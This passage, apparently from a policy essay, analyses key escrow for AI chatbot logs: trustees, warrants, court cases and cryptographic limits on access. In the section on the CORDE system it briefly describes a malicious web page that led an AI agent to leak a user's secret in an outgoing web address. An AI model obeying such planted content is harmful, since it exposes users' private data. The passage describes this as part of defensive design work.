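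The trustees' own files would be valuable too. Neumann et al. cite the case of Chinese hackers who broke into Google and gained access to its database of surveillance targets. A spy could use such a list to learn which agents were under suspicion. If trustees keep the names from every order they receive, a thief could learn who is under investigation without decrypting anything. Giving the trustees only record numbers would reduce this risk but make it harder for them to tell whether an order covers the right person.

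### The defenders' replies, and when they work

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI, defended Clipper in 1994 by warning that without it, communications would become "immune from lawful interception" (reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare, 2005). The early evidence didn't support this fear. Blaze reported that American investigators met encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could usually find readable text elsewhere, such as on a suspect's computer. A chatbot user's phone may also hold a copy of the conversation, which an investigator could seek before asking any trustee.

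The cryptographer Silvio Micali's "fair" cryptosystems, presented in 1992, were a technical reply to the fear of government key holders. Users create their own keys and divide them among several trustees, who don't have to be government agencies. Each trustee can check that its piece is genuine without learning the key, so a criminal can't satisfy the rules by depositing nonsense. This prevents the cheating that Blaze later found in Clipper. The scheme doesn't protect users if a law compels all the trustees to hand over their pieces, or if an investigator loses the decrypted text.

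In 2019, a working group organized by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Princeton University suggested narrowing the debate over police access to data stored on phones in police custody, and setting aside messages in transit. It did not endorse a particular design. Police need the physical phone for this kind of access, which makes mass searches much harder. AI logs are also stored data, but millions of them sit together on the developer's servers, so they lack this physical limit. The trustees would have to limit mass searches themselves by refusing bulk requests.

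The best defense of escrow for AI logs is that the developer can usually read them already. Clipper would have given the government access to calls that only the callers could otherwise understand. An ordinary AI developer keeps readable conversations, and police with a valid order can get them without asking a trustee. Escrow adds protection if the developer replaces those readable copies with encrypted ones, deletes the encrypted copies as early as it deleted the readable ones, and keeps no other copies. In the illustrative figures, an attacker's chance of reading the archive falls from 5% to 0.04%.

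But the benefit could disappear if the stronger lock makes the developer comfortable keeping more conversations. If it used to delete them after 30 days and now keeps them for five years, it holds about sixty times as many at any moment. The expected number of stolen conversations would then fall by only a little more than half, despite the much stronger lock. With a 1% chance of an event that reaches every trustee, the expected number would be slightly higher than before.

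The reply fails completely for a service that keeps no logs, such as WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, because escrow would create the archive it then has to protect. The arguments from 1997 and 2015, including the loss of forward secrecy, apply almost unchanged to such a service. A law that required every AI service to use escrow would improve privacy for people whose conversations are now readable, but reduce it for people who had chosen a service that keeps no logs.

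## From a legal demand to an opened record

Suppose the warehouse burns down on Friday, and a detective wants to know whether the former employee planned the fire with a chatbot. The AI service keeps its logs in escrow, with accounts and conversations under separate keys, and opening any record requires the developer and two of three trustees. The number of people whose records her search affects depends mostly on whether she already has a name, a piece of text, or neither.

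### The steps of an opening

With a name, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The detective gets a warrant and sends it to the developer and the trustees. It specifies the account, the dates, the crime and which keys the trustees may use.
2. Each trustee confirms with the court that the warrant is genuine, that the court has authority over the trustee, and that the request has clear limits.
3. The developer sets the suspect's encrypted records aside so that routine deletion doesn't destroy them.
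4. The developer lists the records that fit the warrant, and the trustees check the list.
5. Two trustees compute their partial decryptions for the listed records and prove that the results are correct.
6. The developer removes the last layer of encryption and delivers the text to the detective.
7. A trustee tells the user which records the detective received and under what order.
8. The user can challenge the opening in court.

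Records may have to be preserved before a warrant is issued, because they can expire while the detective is still applying for it. This conflicts with the safeguard described earlier, in which the trustees make a new key every month and later destroy the old one. If they keep the October key for one suspect, everyone else's surviving October conversations can still be opened too. With ElGamal, they can avoid this by moving the suspect's records to a new key made for the case. Each trustee combines its partial decryption with a fresh piece of encryption under the case key, and together these produce the same record encrypted under that key. Nobody reads the records during the transfer, and the trustees can destroy the October key on schedule.

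Notice comes late in the list because a suspect who hears about a warrant may destroy other evidence. Without that danger, it should come before the trustees decrypt anything. In the New York prosecution *United States v. Kim*, the defendant's lawyers knew about a demand to OpenAI in time to fight it. On June 15, 2026, they argued that it was too broad and would expose privileged lawyer-client communications, according to Inner City Press (2026). The judge told OpenAI the same day not to respond until the court had decided. The privilege argument may fail, since another Manhattan judge had already refused to protect a defendant's conversations with Claude, as Best Lawyers reports. But winning it would have helped the defendant much less if OpenAI had already handed over the text.

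A challenge after delivery is even weaker. In the geofence case discussed below, a trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Constitution, but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on it in good faith. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that this good-faith exception will defeat the defendant again, even though he has since won in the Supreme Court. The check in step 2 may therefore protect users better than the right to sue in step 8.

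### A known account

The warehouse case is the easiest for an escrow to handle. If the suspect had 40 conversations that week, the trustees open 40 records. The detective learns about him and anyone he mentioned, and nobody has to search other users' records.

American law probably requires a warrant for the text of AI usage logs. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law on data held by service providers, covers both prompts and answers. Courts have long treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications, and search queries as the contents of those communications. The FBI acted as if the paper's argument were right when it used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. OpenAI says it discloses user content to law enforcement only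 for "a valid warrant or equivalent", while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

The Act sets lower requirements for some other data, in some cases only a subpoena, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). Under content escrow, investigators could therefore get the readable part of the log without a warrant or a trustee's involvement. Encrypting those fields would let someone outside the company look at the subpoena, though the legal standard would stay the same.

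How the Act applies to the trustees is less clear. It regulates companies that provide communication or computing services, and a law firm that holds a key share doesn't obviously provide either. A designer would need a contract, and perhaps a new law, to settle which orders a trustee must obey.

Escrow would hardly change the result for the suspect, because the detective would get the same text, perhaps a few days later. Other customers would benefit, because their conversations would stay locked while the developer's staff dealt with the warrant.

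### Bank records, phone locations and chats

The Constitution gives bank customers much less protection because of the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Miller*. The Court reasoned that the depositor had voluntarily given his checks and deposit slips to the bank, whose employees saw them in the ordinary course of business. Three years later, the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Under this *third-party doctrine*, people who reveal information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it to the government.

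The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on June 29, refused to extend the doctrine to phone locations. In May 2019, a man had robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they got a *geofence warrant*, which ordered Google to find the phones that had been within 150 meters of the building:

1. Google produced location data, without names, for 19 users who were in the area during a one-hour period.
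2. The police chose nine of them, and Google produced their movements over two hours, including outside the area.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google gave their names. One was Okello Chatrie.

The Court held that obtaining this data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though it covered only two hours and Google held the records. Location data is far more revealing than a deposit slip, and people don't use an ordinary phone service so that the company can look at their movements. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, so the appeals court must now determine whether the warrant had probable cause for each of the three steps and described each search narrowly enough.

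The decision helps users of AI services, but how much it helps them is unsettled. The Court compared location histories to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. An AI chat about a biopsy seems to belong on that list. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory for criminal defense lawyers, argues that prompts are no different from search queries, which reveal just as much about a person's private life.

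But the holding concerns location, and *Miller* is still good law, as WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* notes. Courts also disagree about Google searches, the closest comparison. Colorado's highest court has ruled that searches are private, while Pennsylvania's held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, according to the lawyer William Fallon. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal court that had decided the question for chatbots.

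Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as a two-part test of how sensitive the data is and whether the user shared it because they wanted the company to have it. Chats easily pass the first part. The second is harder to pass because a prompt is a message to the company's own model. A user could argue that they wanted a reply from a machine and never meant the company's staff to read the question.

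Escrow might strengthen that answer, because *Miller* relied partly on bank employees having seen the checks, and employees can't see a conversation that the server has locked. The government has a better argument when a company pays contractors to read chats. No court seems to have considered this distinction, so designing a system around it would be unwise.

### A known text whose author is unknown

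In the child-safety case mentioned earlier, the undercover agent was chatting with the administrator of several websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator shared ChatGPT prompts that were unrelated to the crime, including one about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Investigators knew him only by a username, so in September 2025 they got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the account that had entered that prompt "on about April 18, 2025" and received particular answers.

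The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data works as a reverse-prompt search, but in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) considers it properly limited. The police already had good reason to suspect a particular person, and nobody else was likely to have entered the same prompt and received the same long answers. A demand for everyone who had typed a certain street address would be different, because it could include a party guest and a pizza driver as well as an arsonist.

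OpenAI returned a spreadsheet, whose contents aren't public. Abdalla reports that the request helped solve the case, while the website Red Hot Cyber says investigators identified the man from details he had shared about himself. Both accounts also differ from Pfefferkorn's on minor details. For example, Abdalla describes the agent as an FBI officer, but Pfefferkorn, who discusses the affidavit at length, says he worked for Homeland Security Investigations.

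Escrow's effect on the outcome would have depended on what OpenAI had locked. With identity escrow, the text would have been readable, so OpenAI could have found the prompt and asked the trustees for one name. The warrant also sought session histories, network addresses and other data for the whole of April, along with details of the man's other conversations. The trustees could have released the name first and waited for a second order before opening anything else.

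With content escrow, OpenAI couldn't have found the prompt. Each encryption uses a new random number, so the same question produces different encrypted text every time. If a service stores 100 million conversations a day and "about April 18" covers three days, the trustees would have to open 300 million records to find one. By the earlier estimate, this would take each trustee about 33 hours on one processor core, so only a refusal by the trustees would prevent the search.

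### What a searchable index would leak

The developer could make locked conversations searchable by storing a fingerprint of each prompt beside the encrypted record. Police who had the exact text of a prompt could then ask the developer to calculate its fingerprint and look for a match. This method is quick, but it reveals much of what the escrow is supposed to protect.

If anyone can calculate the fingerprints, a thief can test guessed prompts, such as "Am I pregnant?", against the whole archive. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but the developer's server needs that key to fingerprint every new prompt. Staff with access to the server could run the same test, and under content escrow the matching records would show the users' accounts.

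A thief without the key could still see which records have the same fingerprint. If 300 records from one week match, 300 people probably pasted in the same text, perhaps a template from their employer. A thief who identified one of them would also learn something about the other 299.

An index of whole prompts would also miss near-identical prompts, because changing one comma changes the fingerprint. Police would soon want to search for individual words, but an index of words leaks far more information. If a fingerprint normally appears in one record out of 10,000 but appears in one out of 20 on the day of an earthquake, it almost certainly stands for "earthquake". A thief could use common words, other news events and seasonal topics to identify more of the vocabulary, and eventually work out roughly what many conversations were about.

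The trustees could instead test for a match without an index. The server would store a fingerprint of each prompt encrypted with the trustees' public key. In the earlier example, in which every calculation keeps the remainder after division by 23 and the private key is 7, the pair (16, 1) encrypts the fingerprint 9. Suppose the police have a text whose fingerprint is also 9:

1. The trustees divide the second number by 9, which gives (16, 18).
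2. They jointly raise both numbers to a random power that none of them knows, say 3. This gives (2, 13).
3. They jointly decrypt the result. The mask is 2⁷, which leaves 13, and 13 divided by 13 is 1. The texts match.

If the police text had the fingerprint 6, step 1 would give (16, 4), step 2 would give (2, 18), and the decrypted result would be 12. Any number other than 1 means no match. The random power prevents the trustees from working out the stored fingerprint from the 12.

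This avoids an index that leaks information, and each test of a record reveals only a yes or no. But the trustees still have to test all 300 million records, and if enough of them colluded, they could also test their own guesses. The method also finds only exact copies. That was enough for the Sherlock Holmes prompt, but it wouldn't be if a suspect remembered his question slightly wrong.

A more basic reason for caution is that police use a search once they know it works. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, it moved location histories to users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. OpenAI received only 71 government requests for user data of any kind in the second half of 2024, but that was about twice as many as in the first half. Pfefferkorn asks what technical changes would make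 OpenAI unable to comply with a reverse-prompt search. Content escrow without stored fingerprints comes close to doing this, because the police could only make a request that no sensible trustee should grant.

But some criminals would escape. If the ChatGPT warrant did help to catch the administrator of those websites, a service that couldn't search would have protected him too.

### A pattern with neither a name nor a text

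The fake flood charity had five accounts. Suppose the police know about the fraud but have neither an account nor an exact prompt, so they ask for everyone who used the chatbot to plan a fake charity that summer.

A person or a program has to read the conversations and judge what they mean, because an equality test has nothing to compare. In an American arson case, the government cited the defendant's question to ChatGPT about whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire, but a worried smoker could ask the same question.

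Suppose the service has 50 million users and the software catches four of the five accounts. If it also wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent users, the police would have 50,000 innocent people to investigate, or about 12,500 for each real account they found.

| What the police have | Records searched | Records opened | Innocent people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known account | Only that account's | 40 | People the suspect mentioned |
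| A known text, without stored fingerprints | 300 million | 300 million | Almost everyone who used the service in those three days |
| A known text, with the equality test | 300 million, for a yes or no each | One or a few | Anyone who entered the same text |
| A pattern | Every conversation that summer | Every one, unless sealed hardware does the reading | 50,000 people wrongly flagged, and everyone whose chats the software read |

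The Supreme Court left the law on searches of this kind almost entirely open, so lower courts must decide whether the police need a reason to suspect each person in the group or only a reason to think the group's records contain evidence. An appeals court in another region had ruled in 2024 that a geofence warrant was a forbidden general warrant, meaning one that lets officers search at will. A demand covering everyone who discussed a subject looks worse than a geofence warrant, which covers a marked area on a map, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a conversation was about a false charity.

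In a separate opinion in *Chatrie*, Justice Jackson pointed out that the police first requested the additional data and account details for all 19 phones, and narrowed the request only because Google insisted. This supports having trustees who can refuse requests in a staged opening. But even the shorter list of nine included three people whose movements led to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. The warrant hardly explained how the police should choose which phones to pursue, and Jackson thought a judge should have approved the later steps.

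Separate keys could enforce that. The trustees could require a new order before opening any text, and another before releasing a name. This would work reasonably well when the search begins with a short list, but it doesn't help produce that list.

### Twenty million conversations for a civil case

The largest known demand for ChatGPT logs came from The New York Times and other newspaper publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it did not protect users from this demand.

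A court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve ChatGPT logs, and that November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had not explained how this endangered users' privacy, given the court's rules restricting the use of the material. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded those of business, education and API customers.

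OpenAI had offered to search for conversations that involved the plaintiffs and produce only those. Wang rejected the offer, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The sample is a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). On March 9, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it began filtering out copied passages, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

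Trustees could have raised the same objections as OpenAI, but the same judge would have ruled on them. If she had rejected the objections, she could have ordered every trustee within her jurisdiction to cooperate. Two trustees abroad might have resisted for longer. But OpenAI would still have been a party to the case, and a judge might not let it avoid producing evidence by sending the keys to Germany and Canada.

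Escrow might even have made a narrow order harder to get. Searching the logs, as OpenAI proposed, and removing people's names both require readable text. If the logs had been locked, the trustees would have had to open all 20 million conversations before anyone could pick out the relevant ones or remove identifying details. A sealed machine could do both without showing the full text to OpenAI's staff, but the developer would have to build it before a judge asked for it.

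Escrow would have helped more during the dispute. While lawyers argue about a preservation order, the developer has to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and in an ordinary service some of its employees can read them until the dispute ends. Escrow would keep them locked unless the court ordered them opened.

### When nobody can wait for a judge

The Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie* that police may still search without a warrant when an emergency is urgent enough. An escrow also needs a procedure for emergencies. If the arsonist's sister calls the police on Friday morning, the trustees may have to act within hours, on the word of an officer they have never met.

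They could limit the damage by opening only the suspect's latest conversations, calling the police station on a number they already know, and requiring a judge to review the case within a few days. The review might discourage officers from describing ordinary cases as emergencies, though it can't make the text secret again.

In February 2026, an 18-year-old who had used ChatGPT killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a secondary school. CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026) reports that OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits in an American federal court, including one from the government of British Columbia, for allegedly failing to warn the police about her.

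As in the warehouse case, a split key wouldn't have made a warning more likely. An employee who gets an alert needs to read the text to judge whether the user is serious. If the text is already in escrow, the employee has to ask the trustees for it, and they have no court order to check because no investigation has started.

The developer could leave flagged conversations unlocked for, say, 72 hours so that its staff could still review them and call the police if needed. But the people whose conversations the software flagged, including novelists and people in despair, would then have the least privacy. Alternatively, one trustee and a trained reviewer could open flagged conversations together, using a separate key that works only for those records. Both would need to be available day and night, and a service with hundreds of millions of users might produce more alerts than they could read.

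Escrow would be more useful in the lawsuits. The families and the provincial government need to establish what the user wrote and what OpenAI knew about it. If the developer's share isn't essential, as in the three-of-four arrangement, the trustees could open her conversations over OpenAI's objection. The families and the government would also need the safety scores and staff decisions from the time, because the conversations alone don't show whether anyone at OpenAI had read them.

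### Why a locked archive is still an archive in Europe

American courts mostly consider whether the police had good enough grounds to look at the data, while European courts also consider whether it should have been stored at all. In *Digital Rights Ireland* and *Tele2*, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled against blanket retention, which requires companies to store data about everybody in case an investigator needs some of it later.

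Escrow can address objections about access well, because it can require a separate order for each record, keep the developer's staff out, and let an independent body refuse. The Court's 2024 ruling in case C-470/21 suggests that technical separation can count in a system's favor, because it allowed some access where the different sets of data are kept strictly apart. Using separate keys for names and conversations is a stronger form of separation than a company rule against combining the two databases. But a court that accepts separation as a safeguard for one kind of data may not accept it for the text of people's conversations, which can identify the author on its own.

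Escrow doesn't reduce the number of people whose conversations are stored. If a government required every AI service to keep all conversations for two years, the archive would include conversations from patients, lawyers and children whom nobody suspected of anything, even if the text was encrypted. Some of them would stop asking the chatbot about sensitive subjects because they couldn't be sure who might open the archive next year. A later parliament could also add crimes to the list of reasons for opening the archive, and the change could apply to conversations already stored.

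The objection is weaker when a company keeps logs for its own purposes and chooses to lock them, because no law requires it to store everyone's data. The EU AI Act also doesn't impose blanket retention, since it requires logging only for certain high-risk systems. A government that combined escrow with general retention would have to justify the retention separately, for example by limiting it to agents that can cause serious damage and deleting other logs early.

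## Limiting and recording what the key holders open

Splitting a key limits who can open records, but not how many records they can open. For payments, *Track me if you can* proposes a remedy called *ephemeral coin tracing*, in which every trace ends after a fixed number of steps.

### A trace that runs out

Every account carries an encrypted tag, which for most people contains a zero. If a court authorizes a trace of Alice, the tracing authority gives her a tag that contains a number assigned to her. Neither she nor the people she pays can tell it from a zero. When she makes a payment, her software multiplies the number in her tag by a fixed prime, q, and adds the result to the recipient's tag. Her remaining money carries the multiplied number too.

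The calculation keeps only the remainder after division by qʰ, where h is the number of steps a trace may last. With q = 5 and h = 3, the divisor is 125. If Alice's number is 2, it changes like this over three payments:

2 → 10 → 50 → 0

The last step gives zero because 5 · 50 = 250, which is twice 125. The tag now looks like an innocent person's, and the authority can't recover the 2 from it, even with its secret key.

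Traces of different ages can share a tag. Suppose the authority is also tracing Bob, whose number is 1, and Alice pays him before he has paid anyone. His tag becomes 10 + 1 = 11, or 2 · 5 + 1, so the authority can see that Alice's number has been through one payment and Bob's through none. Bob pays Carol, and her tag becomes 55, or 2 · 25 + 1 · 5. Carol pays Dan, which gives 275 and leaves a remainder of 25. Alice's number has now expired, while Bob's will last until Dan's next payment. A real system spaces the numbers much further apart, because each payment leaves copies in two accounts, and two copies of Bob's 1 could otherwise be added together and mistaken for Alice's 2.

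The payer's software can update a tag without reading it. In one version, a variant of ElGamal hides the number in an exponent, so raising both parts of the ciphertext to the power q multiplies the hidden number by q. The ledger rejects a payment unless it comes with a proof that the tag was updated correctly.

A prototype of this version allowed ten steps and 28 distinguishable identifiers. One laptop core read a tag containing all 28 in 1.33 seconds. Each tag is 0.75 kilobytes. Updating a tag and proving the update takes about 55 milliseconds. Another version can hold 341 identifiers in a 4.1-kilobyte tag. A third should resist quantum computers and can hold thousands, but its tags are about 220 kilobytes each.

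A suspect could try to use up the ten steps with ten tiny payments. The ledger can make this harder by counting only payments above a minimum amount, or by counting one step per fixed period. The authority can also obtain a new warrant and issue a new tag.

The scheme limits how far each trace spreads, but not how many traces the authority starts. The 28 identifiers are the most that one tag can distinguish, and several people can share an identifier. *Track me if you can* leaves a quota on the authority itself for future work. Expiry also doesn't erase the record of where the money has been, because the older tags stay unchanged on the ledger and the authority can still read them.

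### What could count as a step in a usage log

A tag traces only money that moves after the authority issues the tag. The detective in the warehouse case wants last week's conversations, and stored conversations don't pass from person to person.

The method would better suit a warrant for future conversations under identity escrow. The suspect's account would carry a tag, and the service would attach a copy of it to each new anonymous record. If each conversation counted as a step, the authority could recognize the suspect's next ten conversations and none after that. But a suspect could use up the ten by starting ten very short conversations, so counting days would be safer.

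For records that already exist, the limit has to come from how the server locks them:

| Possible step | What cryptography can enforce | What depends on policy |
|---|---|---|
| A period, such as a month | The October key can't open November's records | The server dates records correctly, and the trustees destroy old shares |
| A session | The key to one conversation can't open another | Somebody decides where a session ends and how many sessions to open |
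| A number of records | Almost nothing, with an ordinary split key | The trustees count openings and stop at the limit |

A limit on the number of records opened is the hardest to enforce because a trustee who has used a key share for 40 records can use it just as easily for a 41st. Each trustee could keep their share in a device that stops working after a set number of decryptions, but this fails if enough trustees have kept copies of their shares elsewhere.

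Sessions are easy to separate, but a developer can easily redefine what counts as one. If a developer treated everything Alice wrote in a year as one session, an order for a single session would open the whole year. If sessions are very short, opening one may not reveal a harmful project that a user has divided among many conversations.

### No key without a public record

Trustees can also make openings visible. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) analyses *transparent decryption*, in which trustees use their key shares only after somebody has entered the request in an append-only log, from which nobody can remove entries. Each trustee stores a fingerprint of the log version it last checked and verifies that the new version extends that one. The trustees in this design are automatic programs, so they can confirm that a request is in the log but not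 that it is reasonable.

Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues (2023), in *Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance*, combined such a log with short-lived keys for each user. The work comes from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and the University of Luxembourg. A longer account by Fetzer, in *Towards Solving Real-World Challenges for Privacy-Preserving Systems*, applies it to an anonymous messaging service:

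1. Each month, Alice and the service create a new secret that can identify her messages from that month.
2. They split it in two. The service keeps one part, and Alice encrypts the other with a committee's public key.
3. Alice attaches her identity to each message, encrypted under the month's secret, and proves that she has done so.
4. Police who suspect her get a warrant from a judge that names her and the months it covers. The service then gives them its part of each secret and the encrypted other part.
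5. The police publish a record of the warrant on a blockchain, with a proof that a judge signed it and that it satisfies the system's rules.
6. The committee checks the proof and decrypts the missing part of each secret. A new committee then takes over.

The public part of the record might show how many people the warrant covers, for which months, and which court issued it. An auditor can read the rest. If a thief steals a judge's signing key and uses it, the court can notice that the blockchain shows more warrants than it has signed. The rules can also reject certain warrants automatically, such as any that covers one person for more than 12 months. Police could get around that rule with a second warrant, but it would leave a record too.

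The committee's members come from a large pool of computers that run the blockchain, and they stay anonymous until they have finished their work. This makes them hard to bribe or threaten in advance. Even a dishonest majority of the committee can't reconstruct a secret without the service's part, and the service and the police can't reconstruct one without the committee. The design assumes the judge and the auditor are honest. Fetzer suggests dividing the auditor's power among several parties, because the auditor can read every warrant. A dishonest service could also withhold the data of users it wants to protect.

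This design works for past messages, unlike ephemeral coin tracing, so it is closer to what a log escrow needs. An AI service could encrypt each of Alice's conversations under her key for that month. If she has 40 conversations a week, an order for one week would open the whole month, about 180 conversations, so weekly keys would fit the warehouse case better. Mass searches would be hard to hide, because a warrant for everyone's October conversations would add millions of people to the public count.

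The anonymous committee is less suitable for a log escrow, because its members can check a judge's signature but can't telephone the court or argue that a warrant is too broad. A log escrow could keep its named trustees and adopt only the rule that they publish a record before they decrypt anything. Andy Rupp, one of the researchers behind the full design, said in KIT's *Misuse-resistant Digital Surveillance* (2023) that several technical and legal challenges remained before it could be used in practice.

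### A log that the user can read

Shiina and colleagues went further with CORDE, their system for AI agents in sealed machines, by letting users see exactly what left the machine:

1. Before anything derived from Alice's data leaves, the software writes a *declaration* containing the exact content, the recipient and the reason.
2. A ledger in separate sealed machines stores the declaration and confirms it.
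3. The software then releases that content to that recipient and nobody else.
4. Alice can read the declaration whenever she likes.

In the demonstration with the café's web page, the declaration showed the user's secret inside an outgoing web address. The user could then report the problem to the provider without repeating the secret. A second AI agent, also inside the sealed machine, read the saved conversation and traced the leak to the malicious page. Its report left out the secret, and the software declared the report before the provider received it.

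CORDE also has to stop the provider from hiding declarations. The ledger numbers each user's declarations and signs the latest number, so if Alice receives numbers 1 to 37 without number 22, she knows one is missing. Before sending any data, her software also checks that the agent's machine writes to the ledger she will later read, so that the provider can't write to one ledger and show her another.

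The test ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with three ledger machines and one NVIDIA H100 chip running Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The agent attempted 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark that imitates services such as Amazon and Spotify. It made an average of 18.5 calls to these services per task, and each call needed a declaration. The average task took 153.66 seconds without declarations and 154.34 seconds with them, an increase of 0.44%. The declarations took 0.8 seconds per task when measured directly, or 0.52% of the total. All 13,402 calls that the outside services received matched a declaration.

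The percentage is small partly because the model was slow. If a faster model finished each task in 15 seconds, the same declarations would add about 5%. The ledger could handle 877 declarations per second, which Shiina and colleagues estimate is enough for about 7,300 agents working at once.

CORDE assumes that the hardware is secure and that somebody trustworthy has checked the software. It also assumes that the provider will avoid any cheating that users could notice. For example, the provider could declare a block of encrypted text that only it can read, but this would leave a suspicious record. CORDE doesn't control what recipients do with the data, and it doesn't guarantee that the records will survive. If too many ledger machines fail at once, users get an error instead of their history. Alice won't mistake the error for a clean record, but she can't tell whether an accident or a cover-up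 caused it.

A log escrow could treat each opening as a disclosure, with the detective as the recipient and the warrant as the reason. But CORDE's ledger stores the exact content of each disclosure, so it would keep a second copy of every conversation the trustees opened. An escrow should instead record a commitment to the text. Unlike CORDE, it also couldn't let a suspect read the declaration immediately.

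### When to tell the user

The Karlsruhe design keeps surveillance secret from its target. *PAPR*, a design for anonymous credentials, lets auditors verify whether an authority has revealed the identity behind a particular credential, and Fetzer notes that the authority can't reveal it silently. Notifying people as soon as their records are opened can alert a suspect, but a journalist can't challenge an opening without being told about it.

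The usual compromise is delayed notice, in which a court keeps the opening secret for a fixed time before the user learns about it. The public count can still go up on the first day, unless the service is so small that a suspect could guess who the new warrant is about.

Delayed notice is harder to combine with a log like CORDE's. If a secret opening were number 22 in the ledger but hidden from Alice, she could infer it from the gap in the numbers. Ephemeral coin tracing suggests a solution, because it gives everyone a tag and most tags contain zero. An AI service could likewise add an encrypted notice to every user's log each month, and nearly all the notices would be empty. At 200 bytes each, notices for 50 million users would total 10 gigabytes a month. The trustees would check the notices against their own lists of openings and release the keys to all of a month's notices a year later.

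Under this arrangement, a court couldn't extend the secrecy for one suspect, because if everyone else's October notice opened and Alice's stayed locked, she would know she was under investigation. The delay would have to be the same for everybody and long enough for most investigations, so many people would wait longer than their own case required. Alice's husband, whom she discussed with the chatbot, would get no notice.

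### Destroying the keys

The trustees can destroy a month's key and still keep evidence of how they used it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, erases the encrypted contents of old log entries but keeps a chain of fingerprints and decisions, which also records the erasure and which an auditor can still verify. An escrow could, for example, delete October's conversations and keep proof that the trustees opened twelve of them. Each fingerprint should cover a random number as well as the text, and the developer should delete that number too. Otherwise, someone could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the fingerprint.

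Some systems only appear to destroy keys. EigenAI's key service automatically blocks the reconstruction of retired keys, according to Alves and colleagues. Whoever controls the service could change this rule for as long as the old shares exist. The agent log by Bindschaedler and colleagues calculates the key for each period from one master secret, so anyone who still has that secret can recalculate a deleted key.

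With a split key, deletion works only if fewer than *t* shares survive. At least *n* − *t* + 1 trustees must therefore destroy their shares, or two in a two-of-three scheme and three in a three-of-five scheme. An inspector can watch a trustee wipe a device but can't rule out a backup elsewhere. Raising the threshold makes theft harder and lets more forgotten backups survive without undoing the deletion.

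Summaries are a more ordinary way for deleted text to survive. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) tested this with AI agents that write notes about their conversations to use as memory. It planted 35 secrets and then instructed the system to delete them. Ordinary deletion left all 35 recoverable. Encrypting each item under its own key and destroying the keys removed the originals, but 22 secrets still leaked through what the model had written about them, 14 of them word for word. A developer that destroys the key to Alice's October conversations therefore also has to delete the chatbot's memory of her biopsy and any summary of those conversations that its safety software wrote.

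### Yearly caps and published counts

A law or contract could also cap the number of openings per year, but the effect would depend on whether the cap counts orders or records. A cap of 1,000 orders would allow a single order for 20 million conversations, like the one in the OpenAI copyright case. A cap of 1,000 records would block that order, but it could also be reached after 25 suspects with 40 conversations each. It would be better to cap both the number of accounts opened per year and the number of records per order.

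Trustees can enforce a cap by refusing to decrypt once the public log reaches it. If enough of them agree to ignore the cap, the cryptography won't stop them. Political pressure is probably a greater danger than secret collusion. If the trustees reach the cap in November and a school shooting follows in December, few governments would wait for the cap to reset in January. An emergency reserve would help, provided that a judge reviews each use and the trustees publish how much they have used.

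Published counts are easy to produce and outsiders can compare them, though they don't prevent anything. Courts, the developer and each trustee should publish their own figures for orders, accounts and records. If the courts report 310 orders and the trustees report 312, someone may have forged two. The trustees should also report refusals, since a trustee that has approved all 312 requests may not be reading them. Accounts and records should be counted separately because officials could reduce the number of orders by putting many suspects in one.

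Trustees who secretly decrypt a record on their own computers won't add it to their count, but they first need a copy of the encrypted record. If the developer holds the only copy of the archive, it can log every record that leaves its servers, and an auditor can compare that log with the trustees' count. This check is weaker in the three-of-four arrangement, where the trustees have their own copy of the archive.

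## Detecting misuse and auditing use without opening conversations

Caps and public counts restrain trustees who have already received an order. But someone has to suspect a user before seeking an order, and nobody can find grounds for suspicion in locked conversations.

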